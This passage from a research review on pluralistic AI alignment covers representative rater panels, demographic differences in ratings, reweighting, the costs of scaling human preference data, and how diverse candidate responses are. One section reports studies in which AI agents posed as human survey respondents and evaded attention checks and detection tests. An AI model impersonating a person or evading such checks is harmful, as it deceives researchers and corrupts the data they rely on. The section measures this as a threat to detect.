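Each type of panel produced a range of outcomes, because the chosen model varied with the random draw. Kirk and colleagues counted one type as better than another if it was at least as likely to reach every level of welfare, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. This test is demanding, because a type of panel that usually does better but occasionally does much worse would fail it.

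Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that was worse for the population. Panels of 100 men also chose worse for the population than representative panels of 100 people. But panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative ones, while leaving people who were not white worse off.

An invented example shows how a less representative panel can raise the average. Suppose that three-quarters of a population is white. White people give model A an average rating of 70 and model B 66, and everyone else gives A an average of 60 and B 70.

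| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White people (75%) | 70 | 66 |
| Everyone else (25%) | 60 | 70 |
| Whole population | 67.5 | 67 |

Model A is slightly better for the population on average. A white panel will nearly always choose it, because its members prefer A by a clear four points. A representative panel rates the two models almost equally, so it will often choose B by chance. The white panel therefore gives the population slightly higher average welfare and would look better on that measure alone, even though it almost always chooses the model that serves the minority badly.

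No panel could have found a model that suited most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Picking at random among four would give 25%, so people agreed to some extent, but they preferred another model more often than not. If people had chosen among all 21 models, the winner's share could only have been lower.

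The panels chose among finished models, but developers use ratings to train models, so the experiment does not show how large these effects would be after training.

### How groups rate the same responses

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so two groups may rate a model differently because they asked it different things. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by drawing everyone's items from the same pool. Its 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific, included 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany; seven did not state a country. The pool held 1,761 prompts with responses, all related to gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to adopt a particular outlook, such as empathy or a belief in patriarchy.

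Each person rated five responses on five qualities: toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, and helpfulness. They rated each quality on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating each response. Raters gave differing answers in 85% of cases. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, 21% also got a rating of toxic, although the two judgments might seem incompatible.

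Ali and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each trait affected ratings with the other traits held constant. It gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between a group and its comparison group. These are the differences that reached statistical significance:

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
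| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 |
| Black people | White people | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black people | White people | Sensitivity and openness | 1.58 |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

The first result is an 18% reduction in odds, though Ali and colleagues describe it as men rating responses "18% less toxic". If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a man who matched her on the other traits would have about a 45% chance. By the same conversion, if a white rater had a 50% chance, a Black rater would have a 59% chance on emotional awareness and a 61% chance on sensitivity and openness.

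The regression included 70 comparisons, so a few would have reached the usual 5% significance level by chance. The results for men, Black people and people in their fifties are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the two differences between conservatives and liberals is weaker. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any quality. That contrasts with the large gaps between countries in the Ghent study, but Ali and colleagues covered only two countries and one subject.

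### Models tuned on one group's ratings

To see whether these differences carry over into a model, Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune separate copies of seven small models on the ratings of different groups. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then labeled each of the tuned models' responses as emotionally aware or not and rated its toxicity from 0 to 1.

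Models tuned on liberals' ratings produced about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on white and Black people's ratings was about the same size. Tuning on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than tuning on men's. In each case, the model that scored better on a quality was tuned on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly on it. These differences appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those tuned on men's.

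Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, but this depends on accepting GPT-4o-mini's scores as the measure of emotional awareness. Black and conservative people did not rate the models tuned on their own feedback, and they might have rated those models higher than GPT-4o-mini did. If GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect the standards of white or liberal raters, they will favour models tuned on those raters' feedback. Ali and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and two human experts, but they checked only 50 responses and did not compare its scores with ratings from the groups concerned. The experiment shows that changing who gives the feedback changes the model, but not which group's model is better.

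### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. Suppose three people rate whether a response is toxic, and two strongly disagree that it is while the third strongly agrees. A majority vote records "strongly disagree". An average, rounded to the nearest option, gives "disagree", which partly reflects the third person's view. Random selection uses one rater's answer, full consensus drops the response, and the fifth method keeps all three ratings as separate training data.

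Every method made the models less toxic than they had been before tuning, but by very different amounts.

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Random selection | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. One weakness of the comparison is that they equalised the number of ratings between demographic groups but not between the five methods of handling disagreement, and the supplement does not give the size of each training set. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping them all retains about three times as many labels as recording one per response. Full consensus retains far fewer, only about 260 responses if raters disagreed about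 toxicity as often as they did overall, so its poor result may simply reflect a lack of data.

The result for averaging suggests that the number of labels is not the whole explanation. Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every label and much better than a majority vote. A likely reason is that majorities are often accidental when only about three people rate each response. If two raters disagree, or three all choose different options, there is a tie, which Ali and colleagues broke at random. A majority vote is then the same as random selection, and the two methods did produce similar results. Averaging uses everyone's answer even when there is no majority.

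The number of options on the rating scale also mattered. When Ali and colleagues collapsed the five options into three, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225, and with two options it shrank to 0.198. The two-option version also discarded every neutral rating, so again it had less data. Changing the training method made a much larger difference. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, against 0.020 for group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for scoring above others to the same prompt. Such choices can change a model more than the choice of raters does, at least on these scores.

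These numbers all measure how polite the models became, not whether they preserved any rater's views. A model trained on all three ratings in the example still ends up with one way of responding, and the test doesn't show whether the dissenting rater would be happier with it. The results support keeping individual ratings to train a less toxic model, which is a different goal from pluralism.

### What a demographic label leaves out

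Differences between group averages can hide how much the members of a group disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white people, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black people. Women, for example, disagreed with one another 62% as much as they would have by chance. The figure for Black people is the highest but also one of the least certain. The 138 Black participants each rated five of the 1,761 responses, so few responses can have had two Black raters.

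Ali and colleagues do not give an alpha for all the raters together. If it were also about 0.38, raters of the same sex would agree with each other no more than raters overall. The small difference between men's and women's average ratings suggests that grouping raters by sex would increase agreement only slightly. Knowing only that a rater is a woman therefore hardly helps a developer predict her judgment of a particular response.

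Even assigning participants to demographic groups takes judgment. Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. GPT-4-turbo first sorted these into categories, but it classed people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked every case by hand. They had to decide, for example, how to count someone who identifies with a religion culturally but does not believe in it.

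Value profiles, an alternative to demographic labels, are short descriptions in ordinary language of what a person cares about. For example, the profile of a rater labelled as a 52-year-old conservative woman might record that she prizes plain speaking, puts family before career and distrusts official advice. A model can use this description to predict how she would rate a response. Developers can also use profiles to group raters who think alike, even if they share no demographic traits, and raters can read and correct their own profiles.

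A rater's profile can be based on what they say about themselves or on their past choices. PRISM contains material for both, because each participant wrote a few sentences about their values and then rated responses in several conversations. The values participants mentioned most often in their self-descriptions were honesty, hard work and empathy, which do little to tell raters apart because few people would reject them. People also describe their own preferences imperfectly. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses.

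Inferring a profile from someone's ratings avoids this problem but requires enough ratings to reveal a pattern. Five responses per person, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, is very few. Profiles also make it harder to check whether a pool of raters is representative, because a census records how many women in their fifties live in a country but not how many people distrust official advice. Some surveys measure values, but a developer would have to ask the raters the same questions to compare them with the survey's respondents.

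### Reweighting an unrepresentative pool

Official statistics count people by age, sex and education, so developers can at least correct a pool of annotators for these traits by weighting, as survey researchers do. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training data through Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies ratings.

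The developer first sorts raters into groups whose shares of the reference population are known. Each rating then gets a weight:

weight = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the raters)

Suppose two groups, A and B, each make up half the population, but A supplies six of every nine ratings and B supplies three. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the ratings, so A's is 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 and B's is 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the developer can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. The developer then rounds the weights to whole numbers and includes each rating that many times. Here each of A's ratings appears once and each of B's appears twice, which gives six from each group.

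Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that real people had judged for offensive language and hate speech. They invented two types of rater. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B was 5 to 30 points more likely. They then trained classifiers, models that assign text to categories, on four versions of the data.

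| Version | Ratings per tweet from A | Ratings per tweet from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, with the original number of ratings | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

For offensive language, the two unbalanced versions produced classifiers with worse calibration, meaning their predicted probabilities were further from the share of raters who found a tweet offensive. The gap widened as the two types of rater differed more. PAIR removed almost all of the gap, and its results were close to those of the representative version.

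Accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, by contrast, hardly differed between the four versions. A classifier that predicts 70% when the true share is 80% still gives the right verdict, so a developer who checked only the verdicts would conclude that the make-up of the pool made no difference. Calibration is the more relevant test for distributional pluralism, where the target is the share.

The results for hate speech were less encouraging. PAIR brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, perhaps because only about 17% of the ratings labeled a tweet as hate speech. It did seem to help on tweets that had divided the original raters nearly evenly. Eckman and colleagues created each version of the data only once, so chance may have affected some of these comparisons. They tested PAIR on tweet classifiers, and it may work differently on preference data for language models.

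The simulation also favours PAIR because membership of A or B was the only source of bias. Reweighting helps only as far as the traits it uses are related to the ratings. In the example based on Ali and colleagues' result, 50% of women and 45% of men would call a response toxic. A pool with three men for every woman would put the overall share at about 46%, and correcting the balance would raise it to between 47% and 48%. This correction is correct but small, and it leaves the much larger disagreements among women and among men unchanged. By contrast, the two types in the simulation were ten points apart on such a response even in the mildest setting.

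Copying a rating also adds no new information. When the ratings of three people from group B count twice, any quirks those people have count twice as well. Survey statisticians estimate how many equally weighted ratings would be as informative by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For six ratings with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, this gives 12² ÷ 18 = 8. The 12 ratings in the adjusted data are therefore about as informative as eight equally weighted ones, fewer than the nine the developer started with. The adjustment makes the pool better balanced but less precise, and the loss of precision grows as the weights become more unequal.

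Reweighting cannot represent a group that has no raters, such as people over 65 in the InstructGPT survey sample. It also cannot correct for differences between the members of a group who sign up for paid online tasks and those who don't. An older person who rates chatbots on Prolific may have little in common with one who has never used a chatbot, and giving more weight to the first person's ratings will not show what the second one thinks.

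## Why human preference data is hard to scale

A developer who wants a model to represent people missing from the annotator pool has to find and pay them. Each additional trait used to define groups multiplies the number of ratings needed.

### What a rating costs

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to £10.50 per person and £15,750 in total, or about 58 pence for each of the 27,172 sets of responses the participants judged. The total excludes Prolific's fees, the cost of running 21 models and the researchers' own time.

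Pay was much higher for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PRISM's participants spent just under four minutes per set of responses, including time spent on the opening survey. At that pace, each Community Alignment comparison would cost $1.80 to $5.80, and all 233,319 would cost about $420,000 to $1.35 million. These estimates are rough because the actual raters may have worked faster or slower.

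Recruiting a representative sample adds to the cost. Prolific required at least 300 people for each of PRISM's two census-matched samples. Prolific's workers outside the United States and the United Kingdom were concentrated in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate country studies, each with its own quota. Volunteers are cheaper but can be even less representative. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, a dataset started by the German non-profit LAION. Ziems and colleagues report that 89% of its annotators were male and their median age was 26.

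Most people in the world would also need the task in a language other than English. For a survey that accompanied Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired professionals to translate 60 prompts and their responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. That made 240 translated sets, and translating 10,000 prompts into the same languages would make 40,000. Raters can avoid translation by writing prompts in their own language, but then they no longer judge the same responses, so a developer can't compare their answers directly.

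Training raters and checking their work also takes time. Community Alignment's raters went through a training phase and attention tests, and auditors read the raters' explanations of their choices.

A developer who wants to know how a population divides over a response also needs several people to judge it. PRISM has one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts. Even ten raters give an imprecise estimate. If a population is evenly divided over a response, the share of ten randomly chosen people who favor it will typically fall anywhere within 31 percentage points of the true 50%.

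Ratings also go out of date, because each one applies to a particular response and newer models write different responses. PRISM's participants, for example, rated models from late 2023. Survey answers, by contrast, stay useful for as long as opinions hold steady.

### How many people a fine-grained target needs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of a group that prefers response A, to within a margin of error e. For a random sample and 95% confidence, the number of people needed is

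n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true share. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the group is evenly split. With p at 0.5 and e at 0.05, n is 384.2, so the developer needs 385 people. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

Surveying one group is affordable, but a developer who divides the population by two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three political groups has 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 120 cells. Filling each cell with 385 people takes 46,200 people per question. Preference datasets contain thousands of prompts, and 10,000 prompts would require 462 million judgments.

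That is about 2,000 times the size of Community Alignment. Pay alone would come to roughly £268 million at PRISM's rate of 58 pence per judgment. The judgments would take about 30 million hours at PRISM's pace, or a year of full-time work for some 15,000 people. If each rater made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the project would need nearly seven million raters.

Even this understates the difficulty, because some cells are rarer than others. A random sample would need 38,500 people to include 385 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Comparing two cells is also harder than measuring one, because both estimates have errors. With 385 people in each cell, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. Samples of that size would often miss a five-point gap, such as the one implied by the toxicity ratings of men and women in the study by Ali and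 colleagues.

No developer needs to collect data this way, and the figures are useful mainly for showing how much missing data any shortcut has to make up for. A typical national poll of 1,000 people would put about eight in each of the 120 cells.

### Estimating small groups from few ratings

One shortcut is to use the answers of similar people. If six of the eight people in a cell prefer response A, the cell's own share is 75%, but eight people are too few to trust. Using the national figure instead, say 50%, would ignore whatever is distinctive about the cell. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

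estimate = w × (cell's share) + (1 − w) × (overall share), with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, and k is the variance of answers within a cell divided by the variance of the true shares between cells. If opinions within cells are split almost evenly and the true shares typically differ from the national figure by about ten points, k is 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25. The cell of eight then gets a weight of 8/33, or 0.24, and an estimate of 56%. A cell of 385 with the same 75% share would get a weight of 0.94 and an estimate of 73%.

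Pollsters often use a more elaborate version called multilevel regression with poststratification. It has three steps:

1. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each person's answer from their traits. In the example it would estimate 14 adjustments, one for each sex, age band, ethnic group and political group, instead of 120 separate shares. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small where the data are thin.
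2. The regression predicts the share in every cell, including cells in which nobody answered.
3. The researcher averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its size. If 60% of a cell of two million prefer A, and 30% of a cell of one million do, the two cells together come to 50%. This last step is poststratification.

The method can therefore give an estimate for a group with no raters, which reweighting cannot do. But that estimate is a prediction from other people's answers, and it depends on the assumptions that participants think like non-participants in the same cell and that traits combine in the way the regression models them. For example, older people might tend to oppose car-free streets and women might tend to favour them, while older women, who drive less, favour them most of all. A regression that adds an age effect to a sex effect will place older women in the middle, unless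 enough of them took part to reveal the difference.

This is a serious weakness for pluralistic alignment. Pooling reduces the average error across cells by moving small groups' estimates towards everyone else's, so it distorts the estimates for small groups with unusual views the most. In the example above, if the true share was 75%, pooling turned an accurate estimate into one that was wrong by 19 points. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups if researchers state its assumptions. They also recommend reporting how many people each cell contains, comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and testing predictions on combinations of traits the model has not seen.

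The third step also needs a count of the people in every cell. As with value profiles, a census usually doesn't include these counts for political views, so the developer would have to estimate them from another survey, which would add that survey's errors.

If 1,000 ratings per prompt were enough for a good regression, 10,000 prompts would take 10 million judgments instead of 462 million. The dataset would still be more than 40 times the size of Community Alignment and would cost about £5.8 million at PRISM's rate.

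### Spending ratings where people disagree

A developer can save more by varying the number of raters per prompt. By the formula above, a response that 95% of people prefer needs 73 raters for a five-point margin of error, compared with 385 when people are evenly split.

Participants in PRISM's opening survey agreed more about the importance of some model qualities than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) between 14 and 16. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Estimating an average to within five points would take about 40 people at a standard deviation of 16, but 104 at 26.

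Developers don't know in advance which prompts will divide people, but a small pilot can find many of them. Twenty ratings for each of 10,000 prompts would make 200,000 ratings. If a tenth of the prompts proved contentious, collecting 1,000 more ratings for each of those would add a million. A large company could collect all 1.2 million.

The pilot would miss some disagreements, though. If a group makes up 2% of the population, about two-thirds of random panels of 20 will contain none of its members. A response that offends only that group would look uncontroversial, and the developer would stop collecting ratings for it. Deliberately including small groups in the pilot reduces this risk, but the developer then has to recruit them for every prompt.

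### Asking the public for principles

A written principle can apply to any number of prompts, so some developers have asked the public what rules a model should follow. This approach builds on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model judges and rewrites its own responses according to a list of principles called a constitution. Ziems and colleagues note that the original constitution drew on Western liberal-democratic sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

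In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans submitted statements about how a model should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as the principles of a constitution, and trained a model on it. Compared with a model trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, this model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics.

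This is a cheap way to get broad public input, but it does not record how a population is divided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. A principle that 30% of people strongly support may not appear in the constitution at all. It is also uncertain how closely a trained model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle.

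General principles may also settle few disputes. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for an ideal model, and the main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Two people who both want a harmless model can still disagree about whether a joke about religion is harmful.

OpenAI instead inferred rules from people's judgments of particular responses. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts. All could read English, but they could write in their native language. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

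OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A researcher and a reasoning model each proposed changes based on these gaps. The researcher noticed some things the model missed, such as the importance participants gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but having a researcher read everything would not work with many more participants. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible.

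Unlike most academic work, the exercise affected the rules. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes expressed what they meant. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Some of the data was also out of date, because OpenAI had generated the baseline responses before it changed how its models handle sensitive requests. OpenAI has since said in *our approach to the model spec* that it is still investing in such exercises.

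Both projects made public input affordable by looking for common ground. Common ground can improve a model's default behaviour, but a developer who wants distributional pluralism still needs to know how many people hold each view.

### AI answers in online samples

All these shortcuts rely on the answers coming from people. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys as an invented person. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

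Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false answers, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). The numbers are small partly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,000 people, a one-point lead is ten people.

Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can complete a survey undetected, but not how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that completes one survey through a link would still have to build a credible history on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that others cannot check the results because Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their reply.

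The best measurement so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person and kept five that people rarely failed but AI agents often failed. Then they ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
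|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be chance, and some of the failures may come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text. But the flagged responses did change the findings. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did (2.33 compared with 0.86). Without the flagged responses, Mechanical Turk's average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

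A Prolific-funded preprint gives lower estimates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the preprint flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The respondents had high approval ratings from earlier work, which may explain part of the gap. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source and that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

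Survey participants who ask a chatbot for help appear to be more common than AI agents that answer on their own. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) flagged 30.55% of responses in studies conducted after 2022, although its method also flagged some answers from before such tools were widely available. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many of the answers read as if a model had written them, though copying doesn't prove that someone used one. The paper also cites an experiment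 in which up to 24% of participants used a model after being asked not to.

These figures mostly concern written answers, and people may be less tempted to seek help when they only have to pick a response. Still, a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better produces synthetic preference data at the price of human data. Such ratings would especially harm pluralistic alignment, because model-written answers vary less than people's do. Suppose people are evenly divided between A and B, but models supply a fifth of the ratings and always choose A. Then 60% of the ratings will favor A, and collecting more from the same source will not correct this.

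Better pay could make people more tempted to have an AI agent do the work. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested one agent whose designer knew their detection tests in advance. The tests never detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. At Community Alignment's lowest rate, 22.5 minutes would earn $10.50, more than the agent cost to run. Developers who pay well therefore have more reason to check who is doing the work, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues expect such checks to make online data more expensive.

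Samples are safest when researchers choose the participants instead of letting people sign up. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the threat from AI as much greater in samples that anyone can join, and almost absent from face-to-face surveys. But fewer people now agree to take part when researchers contact them. The Pew Research Center's response rate for telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. At 6%, researchers would have to contact 770,000 people to get the 46,200 answers that 120 cells require for a single question.

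## How the choice of candidate responses limits what can be learned

Even a representative panel of raters can choose only among the responses a developer shows them. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about giving grief time. If the model that generates the candidate responses writes only secular ones, a religious rater will pick whichever seems kindest, and the data won't show that she wanted a religious one.

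### Why more raters don't help

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose a response earns some points for warmth and some for religious content. When both candidates are secular, neither earns points for religious content, so that part of the reward cancels out. A reward model that adds points for religious content and one that subtracts them then fit the ratings equally well, however many people supply them.

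Developers usually draw candidates independently from one or more models, and preference training has often narrowed the range of what those models write. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites studies in which such training reduced variety across a range of tasks and made co-written texts more alike. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, training left a model that gave the majority's answer 98% of the time. Four independent responses from that model would include the minority's answer about 8% of the time, so the 40% who prefer it would rarely be able to choose it in the next round of ratings.

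### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models leave out answers that people want by comparing people's choices with models' replies to 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or travel ideas. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, with four responses to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers picked the other three from replies the same model had written to express particular values. Two came from opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced between them.

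About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, tolerance and participation.

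A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced response 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression response 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries, the scores centred on the balanced position, with many people on either side. The scores were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts were ordinary.

Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

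The models' English answers matched the preference scores of 41% of people. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the minimums were 0.60 and 0.65, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but someone with 0.7 and 0.5 would not. A single unusual model could therefore lower a minimum and add many more people to the count.

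The calculation also leaves out every choice of the default response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so that side had two of the four options. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. It would probably also raise the 41%. Many people evidently like the models' ordinary answers even when they can choose something else.

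Another problem with leaving out the default is that few choices remain per person. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant saw about seven prompts on each, and a typical American would have fewer than three choices left. If everyone made three choices at random among the traditional, balanced and secular-rational responses, about 74% of them would still appear to lean one way or the other. The models' scores vary less because they average over roughly 21 prompts per dimension. The survey therefore probably exaggerates how much individuals differ. It gives better evidence about whole populations, which chose traditional responses about as often as secular-rational ones.

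Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four independently drawn responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and only 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably add the missing values.

Other evidence that models answer alike is weaker than it first seemed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of models' responses to the same prompt on a scale where identical texts score 1. At least 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, while responses to unrelated prompts almost never did. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They found that among same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas,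 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The share in *Artificial Hivemind* is still two to three times as high.

Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that models had written most of them. The YouGov survey includes a human comparison, but its participants chose among model-written replies and might have written something different themselves.

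### Asking for several answers at once

When a developer draws candidate responses independently, the first has no effect on the second. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response appearing in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt to instruct one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in the same text, so the earlier responses influence the later ones.

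One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent replies from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new prompt, one reply suggested that the user might need a break or some company, and another offered to talk through the task. A third proposed working for just five minutes, and the last pointed out that life isn't all about productivity.

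The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. To reach 60% with independent draws, a developer would need about 23 responses per prompt instead of four, even if traditional responses were equally likely on every prompt, and few raters would read that many.

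Even so, 40% of the sets had no traditional response and 47% had no survival response. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about these values but don't express them by default, and the higher coverage supports this for two very broad dimensions. It is weaker evidence that models have learned the views of small communities that appear rarely in training text. A model prompted for diverse values can use only what it has learned, and the religious consolation it writes may seem inauthentic to believers.

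Asking for variety can also change the wording more than the content. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that encouraged original metaphors, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The responses became more varied as measured by text similarity, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 under the strongest prompts, an increase that could be due to chance. These prompts asked for one metaphor at a time, so negatively correlated sampling may do better. Developers who use it should still count the distinct positions in a candidate set instead of relying on a similarity score.

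### Training on more varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether varied candidates help a model learn values. They paired about 6,000 opening prompts from the PRISM dataset with three sets of candidates: independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o served as the rater, picking the candidate that best expressed a given value.

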